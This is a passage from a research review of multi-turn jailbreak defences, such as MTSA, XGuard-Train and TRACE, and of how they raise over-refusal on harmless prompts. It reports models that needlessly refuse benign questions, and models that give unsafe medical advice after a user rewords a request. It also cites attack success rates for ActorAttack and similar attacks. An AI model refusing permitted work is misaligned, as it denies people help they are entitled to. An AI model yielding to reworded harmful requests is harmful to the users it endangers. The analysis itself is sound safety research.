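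Before building their attack, Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4o what each of 100 harmful actions was and how to do it. GPT-4o answered 96% of the definition questions and refused every request for instructions. The team could have roughly estimated over-refusal by asking the Llama models the same definition questions before and after training. They also had harmless examples from XSTest, but used them only to check the accuracy of the judges.

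The studies of intermediate turns also lack over-refusal tests. Yan and colleagues report no over-refusal benchmark for MUSE-D. He and colleagues write that TRACE avoids unnecessary over-refusal, but their evidence consists of attack success rates and tests of knowledge, mathematics and science. They took their training requests from WildJailbreak but report no results on its harmless prompts for measuring over-refusal. Their limited-help pairs may well reduce refusals, but they have not tested this directly.

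### Whether MTSA's XSTest result answers the objection

Guo and colleagues tested for over-refusal, and their table shows an improvement. The XSTest score fell by 5.2 points on Zephyr and by 8.8 points on Llama-2-7B-chat. If these are refusal rates for harmless prompts, they are direct evidence that a model can become much harder to jailbreak over several turns while refusing fewer ordinary questions.

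In the text of the same paper, however, Guo and colleagues report a 5.62% increase in the rate of wrongful refusals after three rounds. This number accompanies a chart of answers to XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, and they do not explain why the table shows the opposite trend.

One possible explanation is that the table's score counts mistakes on both sets of prompts. Fewer harmful answers to the unsafe prompts could then lower the score even as refusals of safe prompts rose. This would explain why Zephyr starts at 28.3%, which would be a surprisingly high refusal rate for a model that gave harmful answers in 74.5% of attacks. It would also explain why the score is better than the original model's after every round of HARM, MART and MTSA on both models. But this is a guess, because Guo and colleagues state that GPT-4 sorts the answers into full refusal, partial refusal and full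 compliance without showing how those labels produce the score.

Even the less favourable figure seems modest. An increase of 5.62 percentage points would be about a quarter of the 20-point rise that Lu and colleagues found on XSTest after SFT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. If the increase is relative to the starting rate, it is smaller still.

This result is of limited use to developers today because the models are old. Llama 2 was already known for refusing safe requests, so a reward for helpfulness had an existing fault to correct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only 6.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts before training, so training could raise that rate much more than lower it. If the table does give refusal rates, Llama-2-7B-chat still refused 25.2% after MTSA, close to the 27.2% that Lu and colleagues present as a serious problem. Guo and colleagues also tried the newer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but as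 the attacker, not the model to protect.

The attack sets also differ. MTSA trains on conversations that its own red-team model conducts with the target, whereas Lu and colleagues used the fixed dialogues of SafeMTData. Because the two studies used different models, data, objectives and harmless prompts, their results can conflict without either being wrong, and neither study shows which difference matters. Guo and colleagues compared MTSA with SFT and DPO and report that MTSA won more often on both safety and helpfulness, but they give no over-refusal rates for those alternatives. Running MTSA on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same four over-refusal tests that Lu and colleagues used would answer the objection much more directly.

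## What happens to answers to single questions

After multi-turn safety fine-tuning, a model often refuses more single questions asked in a new conversation. Refusing more harmful questions makes the model safer, but refusing more harmless ones makes it less helpful, so the two kinds of question need separate tests.

### Plainly worded harmful requests

An attacker who gets an answer to a plain request doesn't need a multi-turn attack. Lu and colleagues therefore also gave their models undisguised harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows the percentage of these requests each model complied with.

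| Model | Original | SFT | DPO | Gradient ascent | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.67 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 5.00 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Chat | 26.25 | 5.42 | 2.92 | 3.75 | 4.58 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 56.67 | 7.08 | 13.33 | 9.17 | 13.33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Chat | 15.83 | 1.25 | 5.83 | – | 4.58 |

Every method reduced every model's compliance with harmful requests. The percentages are consistent with a test of 240 requests. If that was the test size, SFT cut the number of harmful answers from 28 to 3 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 136 to 17 on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

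The SFT and DPO results show the effect of attack dialogues most clearly, because the data for the other two methods also included single harmful requests. In SafeMTData the refusal comes only after several turns, yet the trained models refused harmful requests in the first message more often.

SFT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct prevented about 10 harmful answers per 100 plain harmful requests, but it also caused about 20 extra refusals per 100 harmless XSTest prompts. The balance between these effects depends on how many sensitive questions are actually harmful. If 100 out of every 10,000 were harmful, the training would prevent about 10 harmful answers and cause about 2,000 extra refusals of harmless questions. One harmful answer may matter much more than one needless refusal, but this model already refused 88% of the plain harmful requests, so there was little room for improvement. There was much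 more room with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, where SFT prevented about 50 harmful answers per 100 requests and caused about 44 extra refusals per 100 harmless XSTest prompts.

### XGuard-Train and a result in the opposite direction

Rahman and colleagues found no such improvement with XGuard-Train. They built this set from 10,000 harmful requests in 13 risk categories, taken from WildJailbreak, and prepared two to five attack plans for each. Running the plans against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 produced 30,695 dialogues. A language model then replaced the harmful answers with refusals that explain why the user's last message is unsafe. The dialogues are more varied than those in SafeMTData, which come from one kind of attack on one model, but XGuard-Train has no harmless conversations either.

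The team ran supervised fine-tuning on a subset of 14,000 dialogues mixed with Tulu-Mix. ActorAttack succeeded 18.9% of the time against the resulting Llama-3.1-8B model, compared with 44% against a model trained on Tulu-Mix alone. The next table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to single messages. Jailbreak Trigger is a test with 13 kinds of disguised request.

| Model and training data | WildGuard, plain (%) | WildGuard, disguised (%) | Jailbreak Trigger (%) |
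|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-Mix | 6.7 | 25.8 | 10 |
| with SafeMTData | 7.3 | 27.3 | 10 |
| with XGuard-Train | 7.5 | 23.7 | 18 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Tulu-Mix | 10.0 | 27.3 | 8.75 |
| with SafeMTData | 11.2 | 26.1 | 8.75 |
| with XGuard-Train | 13.1 | 28.8 | 5.5 |

Adding attack dialogues slightly raised the rate for plain requests in all four comparisons, whereas Lu and colleagues saw it fall by 10 to 50 percentage points in their four chat models after SFT. The choice of attack dialogues can't fully explain the difference, because both teams ran SFT on SafeMTData.

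The different baselines could explain the opposite results. Lu and colleagues measured the change from the original chat model, while Rahman and colleagues measured it from models trained on Tulu-Mix alone, which already refused about 93% of plain harmful requests for Llama and 90% for Qwen.

Both results could describe the same model. Suppose a chat model complies with 20% of plain harmful requests, and further training on general data alone would reduce this to 4%. If training on general data plus attack dialogues reduces it to 5%, compliance is 15 points lower than before the training but 1 point higher than it would be with general data alone. Lu and colleagues did not train a model on UltraChat alone, so their figures can't rule this out.

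Attack dialogues might also weaken refusals slightly. In each one, the assistant answers the first few messages about a dangerous subject. If training also rewards those answers, the model may become more likely to answer a first message about such a subject.

Rahman and colleagues report the same 1:2 mixing ratio for both sets of attack dialogues, although the XGuard-Train subset is about eight times the size of SafeMTData. If they used all of SafeMTData, the two models were trained on very different amounts of Tulu-Mix, and the model trained on Tulu-Mix alone can match at most one of those amounts. This could explain some of the small differences in the table.

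### How large a difference has to be

Small differences can also arise by chance, because each test contains only a sample of the questions people might ask. For a rate p measured on n prompts, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

A refusal rate of 28% on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72 / 250), or about 5.6 percentage points. The rate on a much larger set of similar prompts could plausibly be from about 22% to 34%.

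The margin for a difference between two models is larger, because it is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. Two rates near 28% have to differ by about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and two rates near 5% by about 4 points. These margins are somewhat wider than necessary, because both models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones. But they leave out the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

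After SFT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on XSTest rose from 6.8% to 27.2%, an increase more than three times its margin of 6.3 points. After DPO, Qwen2.5-14B-Chat's rate rose from 4% to 6.4%, which is within its margin of 3.9 points, so this is not clear evidence that DPO caused extra refusals.

The rises with XGuard-Train on Llama and Qwen are too small to show that it weakens refusals of plain harmful requests. The 0.8-point rise on Llama would exceed its margin of error only on a test of nearly 8,000 requests, far more than WildGuard contains. The 3.1-point rise on Qwen would do so only with about 800.

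On Jailbreak Trigger, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose from 10% to 18%, which is harder to dismiss as chance. The published percentages fit a test of 400 prompts, which would give the rise a margin of error of about 5 points. The model gave nearly twice as many harmful answers, though Rahman and colleagues describe this as slightly higher vulnerability. Qwen's rate fell by 3.25 points, which is within the margin of error.

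### What the converted XSTest score measures

Rahman and colleagues also report an XSTest score, calculated as 100 minus "refusal accuracy". Llama scores 24.0 with Tulu-Mix alone, 28.7 with SafeMTData and 28.0 with XGuard-Train, while Qwen scores 34.9, 36.2 and 27.8. These scores are easy to mistake for over-refusal rates, which would make XGuard-Train look strikingly successful on Qwen.

The six XSTest scores, however, are very probably error rates over the full set of 450 prompts, counting both refusals of safe prompts and harmful answers to unsafe ones. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. All six scores correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 450, but 28.7% does not correspond to a whole number out of either 250 or 200.

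Two models with the same combined error rate on XSTest can differ greatly in safety and helpfulness. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a paper on how well models retain safety training, reports the two halves of XSTest separately for a model trained to give fixed refusals. The model refused 9.2% of the safe prompts (23 mistakes) and 76% of the unsafe ones (48 mistakes), for a combined error rate of 15.8%. A model that refused 28.4% of the safe prompts and all the unsafe ones would have the same combined error rate, but it would be much safer and much less helpful.

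After training on XGuard-Train, Qwen made 32 fewer mistakes, a slightly larger drop than chance would explain. Llama made 18 more, which is within the margin of error. Neither result shows whether the models refused harmless questions more often.

### XGuard-Train and Red Queen Guard on harmless questions

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by another team, fills this gap. It tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training on XGuard-Train, and after DPO on Red Queen Guard, whose creators had not tested for over-refusal. (The paper's own defence shares its name with two other methods but is unrelated to them.) The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the model answered in full. The remainder includes partial answers as well as refusals.

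| Training | XSTest (250 prompts) | PHTest (2,077 prompts) | Average multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 93.2 | 74.9 |
| XGuard-Train | 91.6 | 83.3 | 44.4 |
| Red Queen Guard | 86.4 | 71.1 | 37.5 |

After training on XGuard-Train, the model fully answered only three fewer prompts on XSTest. On PHTest, which is much larger, the share of full answers fell by 9.9 percentage points, about five times the margin of error. A developer who looked only at XSTest would probably conclude that XGuard-Train had no side effects.

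Red Queen Guard's performance worsened more, by 6.4 points on XSTest, just beyond the margin, and by 22.1 points on PHTest. This is strong evidence that its unchanged knowledge and chat scores do not show that it left helpfulness intact. Miah and colleagues were comparing these models with their own defence, which is some reason for caution, but a gap of 22 points on 2,077 prompts is hard to attribute to small differences in setup.

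Their own defence did much better on both measures. Its average multi-turn ASR was 14.5%, and the model fully answered 93% of PHTest's harmless prompts. The defence trains the model to reason about the user's intent before each answer, and its training data include harmless conversations on sensitive subjects.

Miah and colleagues also tested the defence with AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that searches for a single disguised message. With ten attempts at each harmful goal, the attack succeeded on 90.8% of goals against the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 38.3% against the defended version. On Qwen3-8B, the defence reduced the rate from 95.8% to 16.7%. The team had split every training conversation into one example per user turn, so the training data also included first messages alone. This may partly explain why the protection extended to single messages.

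### Adding attack dialogues to single-turn data

Lu and colleagues tested whether attack dialogues cause more over-refusal than ordinary safety data would, which comparing a model before and after training doesn't show. They used circuit breaking to train two versions of each of three models, one on single-turn harmful examples and the other on the same examples plus data from SafeMTData. Each cell gives the original rate, the rate after training on single-turn data and the rate after training on the combined data, in per cent.

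| Model | ASR under ActorAttack | XSTest refusals | PHTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Chat | 76 → 63 → 15.5 | 6 → 9.2 → 20.4 | 5.6 → 14.66 → 43.67 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.5 → 36.5 → 16.5 | 6.8 → 12 → 23.6 | 13.67 → 26 → 52 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 70 → 46 → 15 | 10 → 28.8 → 45.2 | 13 → 23 → 50 |

The added data greatly improved all three models' protection against ActorAttack but roughly doubled or tripled their refusals on PHTest. Refusals rose for every model on all four over-refusal tests, and 11 of the 12 increases exceed their margins of error. The exception is Mistral on OKTest, where refusals rose from 28% to 32.33%.

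The single-turn data also caused part of the over-refusal. Averaged over the four tests, it accounts for about a fifth of the total rise in over-refusal on Qwen, 30% on Llama and 37% on Mistral. Mistral's XSTest refusals nearly tripled before Lu and colleagues added any data from attack dialogues. Mistral originally complied with more than half of plain harmful requests, so it had more to learn from the single-turn examples.

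The benefit of the extra data also depended on the attack. On Qwen, single-turn data alone reduced RedQueen's success rate from 39.5% to 11.5%, and the extra data reduced it by only another 6 points, to 5.5%. The largest improvement was against ActorAttack, the attack used to generate the dialogues in SafeMTData. A developer concerned mainly with attacks like RedQueen would get much less protection for the same rise in refusals.

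It is less certain that the conversational form of the data caused the extra refusals. Lu and colleagues did not add an equal amount of new single-turn data for comparison, so the rise could come partly from training on more harmful material. The paper's appendix also describes the added items as harmful answers with "their corresponding single-turn queries", so the model may have been trained on each harmful answer paired with a single message rather than the whole conversation. If that message was one of the innocent-looking questions from an attack dialogue, the training would have taught the model to treat such questions as harmful even on their own. The comparison shows the effect of material taken from attack dialogues, but not necessarily of training on long conversations.

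### Over-refusal from single-turn training

Safety training on single prompts can cause just as much over-refusal as training on attack dialogues. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on toxic prompts paired with refusals raised the refusal rate to above 20% on harmless prompts that look toxic. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model on adversarial prompts raised refusals of ordinary harmless prompts from 4.5% to between 32% and 36%. A control run with the same amount of computation did not explain the rise, which is good evidence that the training data caused it.

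Even training on a narrow subject can affect how a model answers unrelated questions. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. The share of unsafe answers across a broader set of safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model refused rose from 2% to 74%. That rise is larger than any Lu and colleagues found on XSTest with attack dialogues.

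These studies differ too much in their models and data to show which kind of training causes more over-refusal at the same level of safety. They do show that replacing attack dialogues with single-turn examples would not necessarily solve over-refusal.

### Multi-turn protection from single-turn pairs

If the conversational form caused most of the over-refusal, a method that uses single-turn data to protect against multi-turn jailbreaks should avoid it. Li and colleagues used such a method, TRACE (Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure), in their experiment with 400 harmful requests and paired safe and harmful answers. The idea is that many different conversations can lead to similar harmful answers, so making those answers less likely could protect against conversations that the model never saw in training.

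TRACE gives more weight to some words than others. For each word of the safe answer, it compares the original model with a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed:

r_j = log π_ref(y_j) − log π_abl(y_j)

G_j = r_j + λG_{j+1}

Here y_j is the word at position j, and π_ref and π_abl are the probabilities that the original model and the altered copy give it. A high r_j marks a word as part of a refusal. G_j adds the scores of later words to r_j, discounted by λ = 0.5 per position. If the three words of "I cannot help" had r-scores of 0.2, 2.0 and 0.4, their G-scores would be 1.3, 2.2 and 0.4. The word "I" would get more weight than "help" because it begins the refusal. Training raises the probability of the safe answer using weights based on these scores.

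The method selects up to ten positions in the harmful answer where the model's probability for the word there is highest relative to the original model's. It trains against those words and against likely alternatives, so that the model can't switch to another harmful wording. A further term penalises large gradients (steep changes in the training objective) to limit damage to the model's other abilities. The setting ξ controls the penalty's strength.

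Li and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the risk over a whole conversation:

risk ≤ [1 − ρ(1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

B is the risk that the original model would have in the contexts the trained model encounters, and ρ is the share of that risk covered by the training examples. Training reduces the probability of unsafe words in those examples by a factor of at least e^Δ. ε limits how much that probability can differ between a training example and a matching point in a conversation, and L is any added risk outside the covered part. If L is zero, the bound is below B only when ρ is above zero and Δ exceeds 2ε, so training must reduce the probability enough to outweigh the difference between single questions and conversations. The team did not measure these quantities, so the bound explains how the method could work but does not predict the results.

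The Llama-3.1-8B results show a clear trade-off. ASR is the average over the seven multi-turn attacks, and the last column covers XSTest's safe prompts.

| Training on the 400 requests | Average ASR (%) | XSTest refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 5.48 |
| SFT | 60.3 | 11.22 |
| DPO | 58.9 | 10.16 |
| TRACE, ξ = 0.01 | 31.3 | 12.15 |
| TRACE, ξ = 0.05 (default) | 27.1 | 17.23 |
| TRACE, ξ = 0.1 | 25.6 | 22.93 |
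| TRACE, ξ = 0.2 | 23.6 | 47.52 |

SFT doubled the refusal rate without making multi-turn attacks any less successful. On the newer Qwen-3.6-27B, TRACE lowered the average ASR from 47.1% to 34.4%, while all seven other methods tried on these requests raised it to between 54.7% and 59.4%. So single-turn data can protect against multi-turn attacks, but only with a suitable training objective.

TRACE still increased over-refusal, by 11.75 points at the default setting, which is about twice the margin of error. The gap between the default and ξ = 0.01 is within the margin, so the XSTest results alone don't show that the milder setting causes less over-refusal, but the steady increase across all four settings makes this likely. The last step is a very poor tradeoff because it doubles refusals for 2 more points of protection.

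The starting models used by Li and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues had almost the same ASR under ActorAttack, about 58%, which allows a rough comparison. Circuit breaking with attack dialogues reduced ASR to 16.5% and raised XSTest refusals to 23.6%. TRACE reduced ASR to 22.1% with 17.2% refusals at its default setting, and to 17% with 47.5% refusals at ξ = 0.2. TRACE may have faced a harder test, because Li and colleagues used a version of ActorAttack that adapts to the model's replies, whereas Lu and colleagues used fixed questions. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that models with strong multi-turn protection refuse fewer harmless questions when attack dialogues are left out of training.

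## Harmless follow-up questions and long conversations

Single-question tests such as XSTest can't show whether multi-turn safety fine-tuning makes a model refuse harmless questions later in a conversation. The closest studies measure how earlier turns affect later answers in released models, but none compares a model before and after this training, so they can't show how the training changes that effect. They still help separate three possible causes of a late refusal: sensitive words, an earlier refusal in the conversation and the number of turns.

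### Refusals by turn number

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called MS-XSB, which has 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. Each scenario makes its prompts harmless. In one, a language learner wants sentences translated, some of which would be harmful requests on their own. Four models from 2024 and early 2025 received the prompts in order, and people sorted the replies into full answers, partial refusals and full refusals.

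DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 70% of the first five prompts and 56% of all 20, which works out to about 51% of the last 15. Qwen2-VL, a model for text and images, fully answered just under 40% of the first five and 27% of all 20.

The decline in these figures is weak evidence that the number of turns itself increases refusals, because the models saw the scenario only in the first turn. After that, they received each new prompt with up to four of their own latest answers, so by the sixth turn even the first answer had dropped out. A model at turn 15 might see a question about buying weapons with little sign that the user wanted it translated, and a refusal could be right. The prompts also came in a fixed order, so the later ones may have been harder.

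### The same question after different histories

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, kept the final question the same and changed only what came before it. Each of the 60 questions asks the model to name, in its opinion, one institution of a given kind that deserves a particular criticism. Nine models received every question ten times in each of four situations:

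- with no earlier conversation;
- after a harmless factual question on the same subject, which the model answered;
- after a much larger version of the same request, written so that the model would refuse it;
- after a similarly large request on another subject.

The table shows how often the models answered the final question in the first three situations, in per cent. Partial answers do not count.

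| Model | Asked alone | After an answered question | After a refused larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

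A single factual question and answer made every model less likely to answer the next question, by 17.8 percentage points on average. The models had not yet refused anything, so an earlier refusal can't explain the drop. The factual exchange may have led them to keep to facts when the user then asked for an opinion. For 53 of the 60 questions, the models that refused did so on the grounds that they couldn't judge fairly, not because of danger, so the drop may not extend to questions about drugs or poisons.

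The effect of an earlier refusal varied by model. After a refusal of the larger request, Opus 5 answered 36.5 points more often than when the question was asked alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 23 points less often. A refusal on another subject raised the answer rate on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 but lowered it significantly on five other models. Jordan did not test an answered harmless question on an unrelated subject, so the change of subject could account for some of that reduction.

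The choice of baseline also matters. All nine models answered the harmless question more often after a refused larger request than after an answered factual question. Comparing only those two situations would suggest that a refusal makes every model more helpful, but three of the models answered significantly less often after a refusal than when the harmless question came alone.

Jordan also tested six of the models on prompts that they sometimes refused, taken from public benchmarks that mostly measure over-refusal. These prompts are closer to the borderline-harmless questions in earlier sections. Refusing a larger request first did not significantly raise any model's answer rate, and Opus 5's fell by 13.3 points.

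Most of these prompts asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan replaced 265 of them with requests to explain the same topic, the models answered 263 of the new requests in all four attempts. This suggests that the type of help requested mattered more than the sensitive subject. But the new requests also differed in wording, and Jordan did not test rewordings that kept the original aim.

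### Long inputs without extra turns

The length of the input can affect refusals even when the user sends only one message. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful tasks to carry out with software tools and padded the input with up to 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of filler. With random filler, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to 10% according to the abstract, but by half according to the results section. The team suspects that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

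*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) found a similar rise in refusals with harmless material. The models read a long description of a fictional world and answered questions about it, some of which contained false assumptions. On those questions, Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate rose from zero with 2,000 tokens of text to about 90% with 128,000, and Claude Sonnet 5's reached about 79% with 512,000. Sensitive words can't explain this, because the questions were about invented solar systems, guilds and creatures.

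These inputs are far longer than a five-turn attack dialogue, which is usually a few thousand tokens, and they add text without adding turns. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) allows a rough comparison by number of turns, because it reports refusal rates for harmful tasks in single-turn and multi-turn tests of eight models. Four models refused more in the multi-turn test and four in the single-turn test. A trained model that refuses more in long conversations might therefore have done so before training, so testing the original model is essential.

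### Explaining a harmless purpose after a refusal

When a model misunderstands a question, people usually try to explain what they meant. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested whether explaining works. They took 398 requests that look harmful and gave each one a harmless purpose. For example, a user asks how to impersonate a celebrity online because they are studying social media marketing.

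They simulated 5,970 conversations of 4 to 12 messages, counting both sides, and tested 14 models. After the opening request, each user message did one of seven things:

- explain the harmless purpose;
- ask again with the purpose included;
- move to a related question that serves the same purpose;
- object to the refusal;
- rephrase the request without explaining it;
- play for time ("let me think");
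- acknowledge the answer ("I see").

The first three count as clarifications. Two of every three conversations contained at least one.

For each request, the team wrote a checklist of harmless information that the user needed, with 18 items on average, and counted how many items the model supplied. They did not measure refusal rates. The table shows seven of the 14 models. The middle columns give the percentage of items supplied, and the last gives the share of conversations in which a judge model rated at least one answer harmful, before and after clarification.

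| Model | First answer | Purpose stated at the start | Conversation without clarification | Conversation with clarification | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5 | 25.2 | 15.3 | 52.5 | 5.6 → 28.9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 13.2 | 35.7 | 17.8 | 37.0 | 13.9 → 31.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 28.5 | 49.9 | 7.9 → 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6 | 67.6 | 44.1 | 66.3 | 24.9 → 65.8 |
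| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 70.7 | 49.6 | 75.2 | 9.4 → 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 63.2 | 42.8 | 65.4 | 4.3 → 22.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.6 | 72.1 | 48.6 | 74.8 | 7.8 → 27.0 |

With clarification, 13 of the 14 models supplied more items than when the user stated the purpose at the start, and DeepSeek-V3.1 came within 1.3 points. Zheng and colleagues infer that a conversation can work better than stating the purpose immediately. However, the conversation score counts items from several answers, while the score for stating the purpose at the start counts only one answer. Conversations without clarification are a better baseline because they also contain several answers. Compared with those, clarification added 17 to 37 points, so the models did respond to the explanation.

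The paper also reports a recovery rate:

recovery rate = 100 × (score with clarification − first-answer score) ÷ score with the purpose stated at the start

The rate ranges from 51.6% for GPT-5-mini to 166.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. A rate below 100% does not mean that the model failed to recover. GPT-5-mini has the lowest rate because its first answers were already the most useful, and its final score was higher than its score when the purpose was stated at the start.

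The next answer scored 16.4 points above the model's average for usefulness when users explained their purpose, 7.1 points below it when they challenged the refusal, and 16.1 points below it when they sent a short acknowledgement. Zheng and colleagues interpret the drop after hesitant or empty messages as a sign of suspicion, but a user who writes "I see" hasn't asked for anything, so a short reply with little new information is normal.

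Conversations that began with a complete refusal gained more from clarification than those that began with a partial answer. They had more room to improve, but the result still suggests that one refusal does not make these models keep refusing. The increase in harmful answers is a real drawback, although part of the increase comes from judging several answers instead of one.

Training on attack dialogues might reduce this recovery, especially with data like Red Queen Guard, in which users who give a protective reason always get a refusal. Running this benchmark before and after such training would test the effect directly, but Zheng and colleagues tested only released models.

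### Follow-ups that only look harmless

An innocent-looking question after a refusal can also continue the harmful request. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) wrote 500 medical scenarios in which a user plans to treat a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, without a doctor. The user asks for medication advice and then follows up twice, for instance asking what doctors usually prescribe.

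Across eight models, 26.4% of first answers gave unsafe guidance, compared with 63% of second answers and 53.1% of third answers. Of the conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later became unsafe. This rate ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models often complied after a justified refusal when the user reworded the request.

A test of harmless follow-ups therefore has to make clear that the user has dropped the dangerous plan or never had one. Otherwise, it would count correct refusals as over-refusal.

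### A safety reward that grows with each turn

Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDialBench*, propose but do not test making safety rewards increase exponentially with the turn number. A harmful answer late in a conversation would then reduce the model's reward during training much more than the same answer at the start. They suggest this because safety scores in their test of multi-turn attacks fluctuated over the first three turns and fell clearly after the fourth.

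The decline may have little to do with conversation length. SafeDialBench consists of 4,053 attack dialogues of 3 to 10 turns, in which people steered the conversation towards harm, so later questions tend to be more dangerous. The published turn-by-turn curves also cover only one of the seven attack types, the one that uses false arguments. A fair test of length would need harmless conversations of the same length, or equally harmful requests at different turns.

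A simple calculation shows how such a reward could teach suspicion of length itself. Let p be the model's estimate of the chance that an answer would be harmful. Suppose a helpful answer earns b, a refusal earns nothing, and a harmful answer at turn t costs c × g^(t−1), where g is the growth per turn. Answering has the higher expected reward only if

p < b / (b + c × g^(t−1))

With b = 1, c = 4 and g = 2, the model should answer at turn 1 if p is below 20%. The limit falls to 3% at turn 4, 1.5% at turn 5 and 0.05% at turn 10. If a question has a 5% chance of being harmful, the model would answer it in the first three turns and refuse it from the fourth on, even if nothing in the conversation had made the question more suspicious.

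A model that could recognise harmless questions with certainty would be unaffected, but models are uncertain about borderline questions. Training only on attack dialogues would strengthen the effect, because such data already rewards refusing in long conversations.

Training more on late turns is reasonable if models fail there more often. But a dangerous instruction is no more harmful at turn 10 than at turn 1, so there is no obvious reason to increase the penalty for it. If developers do increase the penalty on late turns, they could multiply the reward for helpful late answers by the same factor. The factor then cancels, and the limit stays at 20%. The training data would also need long harmless conversations in which the model could earn the larger reward.

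### A controlled test

To separate the causes, a tester could take a set of harmless questions and ask each one at turns 1, 5 and 10. For the question about how investigators detected a historical poisoning, the later versions would follow one of three histories:

- **Neutral:** the user asks about an unrelated everyday subject, such as planning a garden, and the assistant answers.
- **Sensitive:** the user asks harmless questions about the poisoning, and the assistant answers.
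- **Refused:** the conversation is the same as the sensitive one, except that the assistant declines one harmless question shortly before the end.

The tester writes that refusal into the history. If the user had asked for a lethal dose instead, the model might refuse the final question because of that request rather than because of the earlier refusal. A separate version could include the harmful request and have the user clearly drop it afterwards. The refusal should come the same number of turns before the final question, whether that question is at turn 5 or turn 10. Every model should receive the same written history, because a trained model would otherwise give different earlier answers.

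The table gives hypothetical refusal rates, in per cent, before and after multi-turn safety fine-tuning.

| History | Turn | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Neutral | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Neutral | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Sensitive | 5 | 7 | 30 |
| Sensitive | 10 | 8 | 45 |
| Refused | 5 | 10 | 34 |
| Refused | 10 | 11 | 49 |

After a neutral history, turns 5 and 10 differ mainly in the number of turns that came before. The refusal rate was the same at both turns before training, but after training it is 8 points higher at turn 10, so the model has learned to treat conversation length as a warning sign. Comparing turn 1 with turn 5 would be less clear, because the neutral history also introduces a change of subject.

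Comparing a sensitive history with a neutral one at the same turn shows the effect of the sensitive history. At turn 5, the gap between them grows from 2 points before training to 18 after, so training added 16 points. Some of that increase may come from changing the subject, because subtracting the earlier gap removes only the effect that was already there. A fourth history, about a harmless subject closely related to the question, would help separate the two effects.

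Comparing the refused and sensitive histories at turn 5 isolates the effect of the earlier refusal. The gap between them is 3 points before training and 4 after, so in this example training hardly changed how the model responds to its own refusals.

To measure the effect of sensitive words in the question itself, the tester would also ask a matched question without them at turn 1, such as how investigators detected a historical forgery. If refusals rise only for the poisoning question, its wording or subject is responsible. If they rise equally for both, the model has become more likely to refuse in general.

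The tester should repeat these tests on a copy of the model trained on the same ordinary conversations but no attack dialogues, because further training alone can raise refusals. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, the control run raised the 8-billion-parameter model's refusals by 8 to 10 points on harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks.

The question set needs to be fairly large because each estimate combines four refusal rates. If the errors in those rates were independent, the 8-point effect of extra turns in the example would have a margin of error of about 7 points with 250 questions and about 5 points with 500.

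## Knowledge, mathematics, coding and chat quality

A model can also become less useful by making more mistakes, even if it refuses nothing. After multi-turn safety fine-tuning, scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests have mostly stayed the same, while scores in mathematics and coding have often fallen by a few points. Few of the experiments include a control that would show whether the attack dialogues caused these losses.

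### Two doses of SafeMTData

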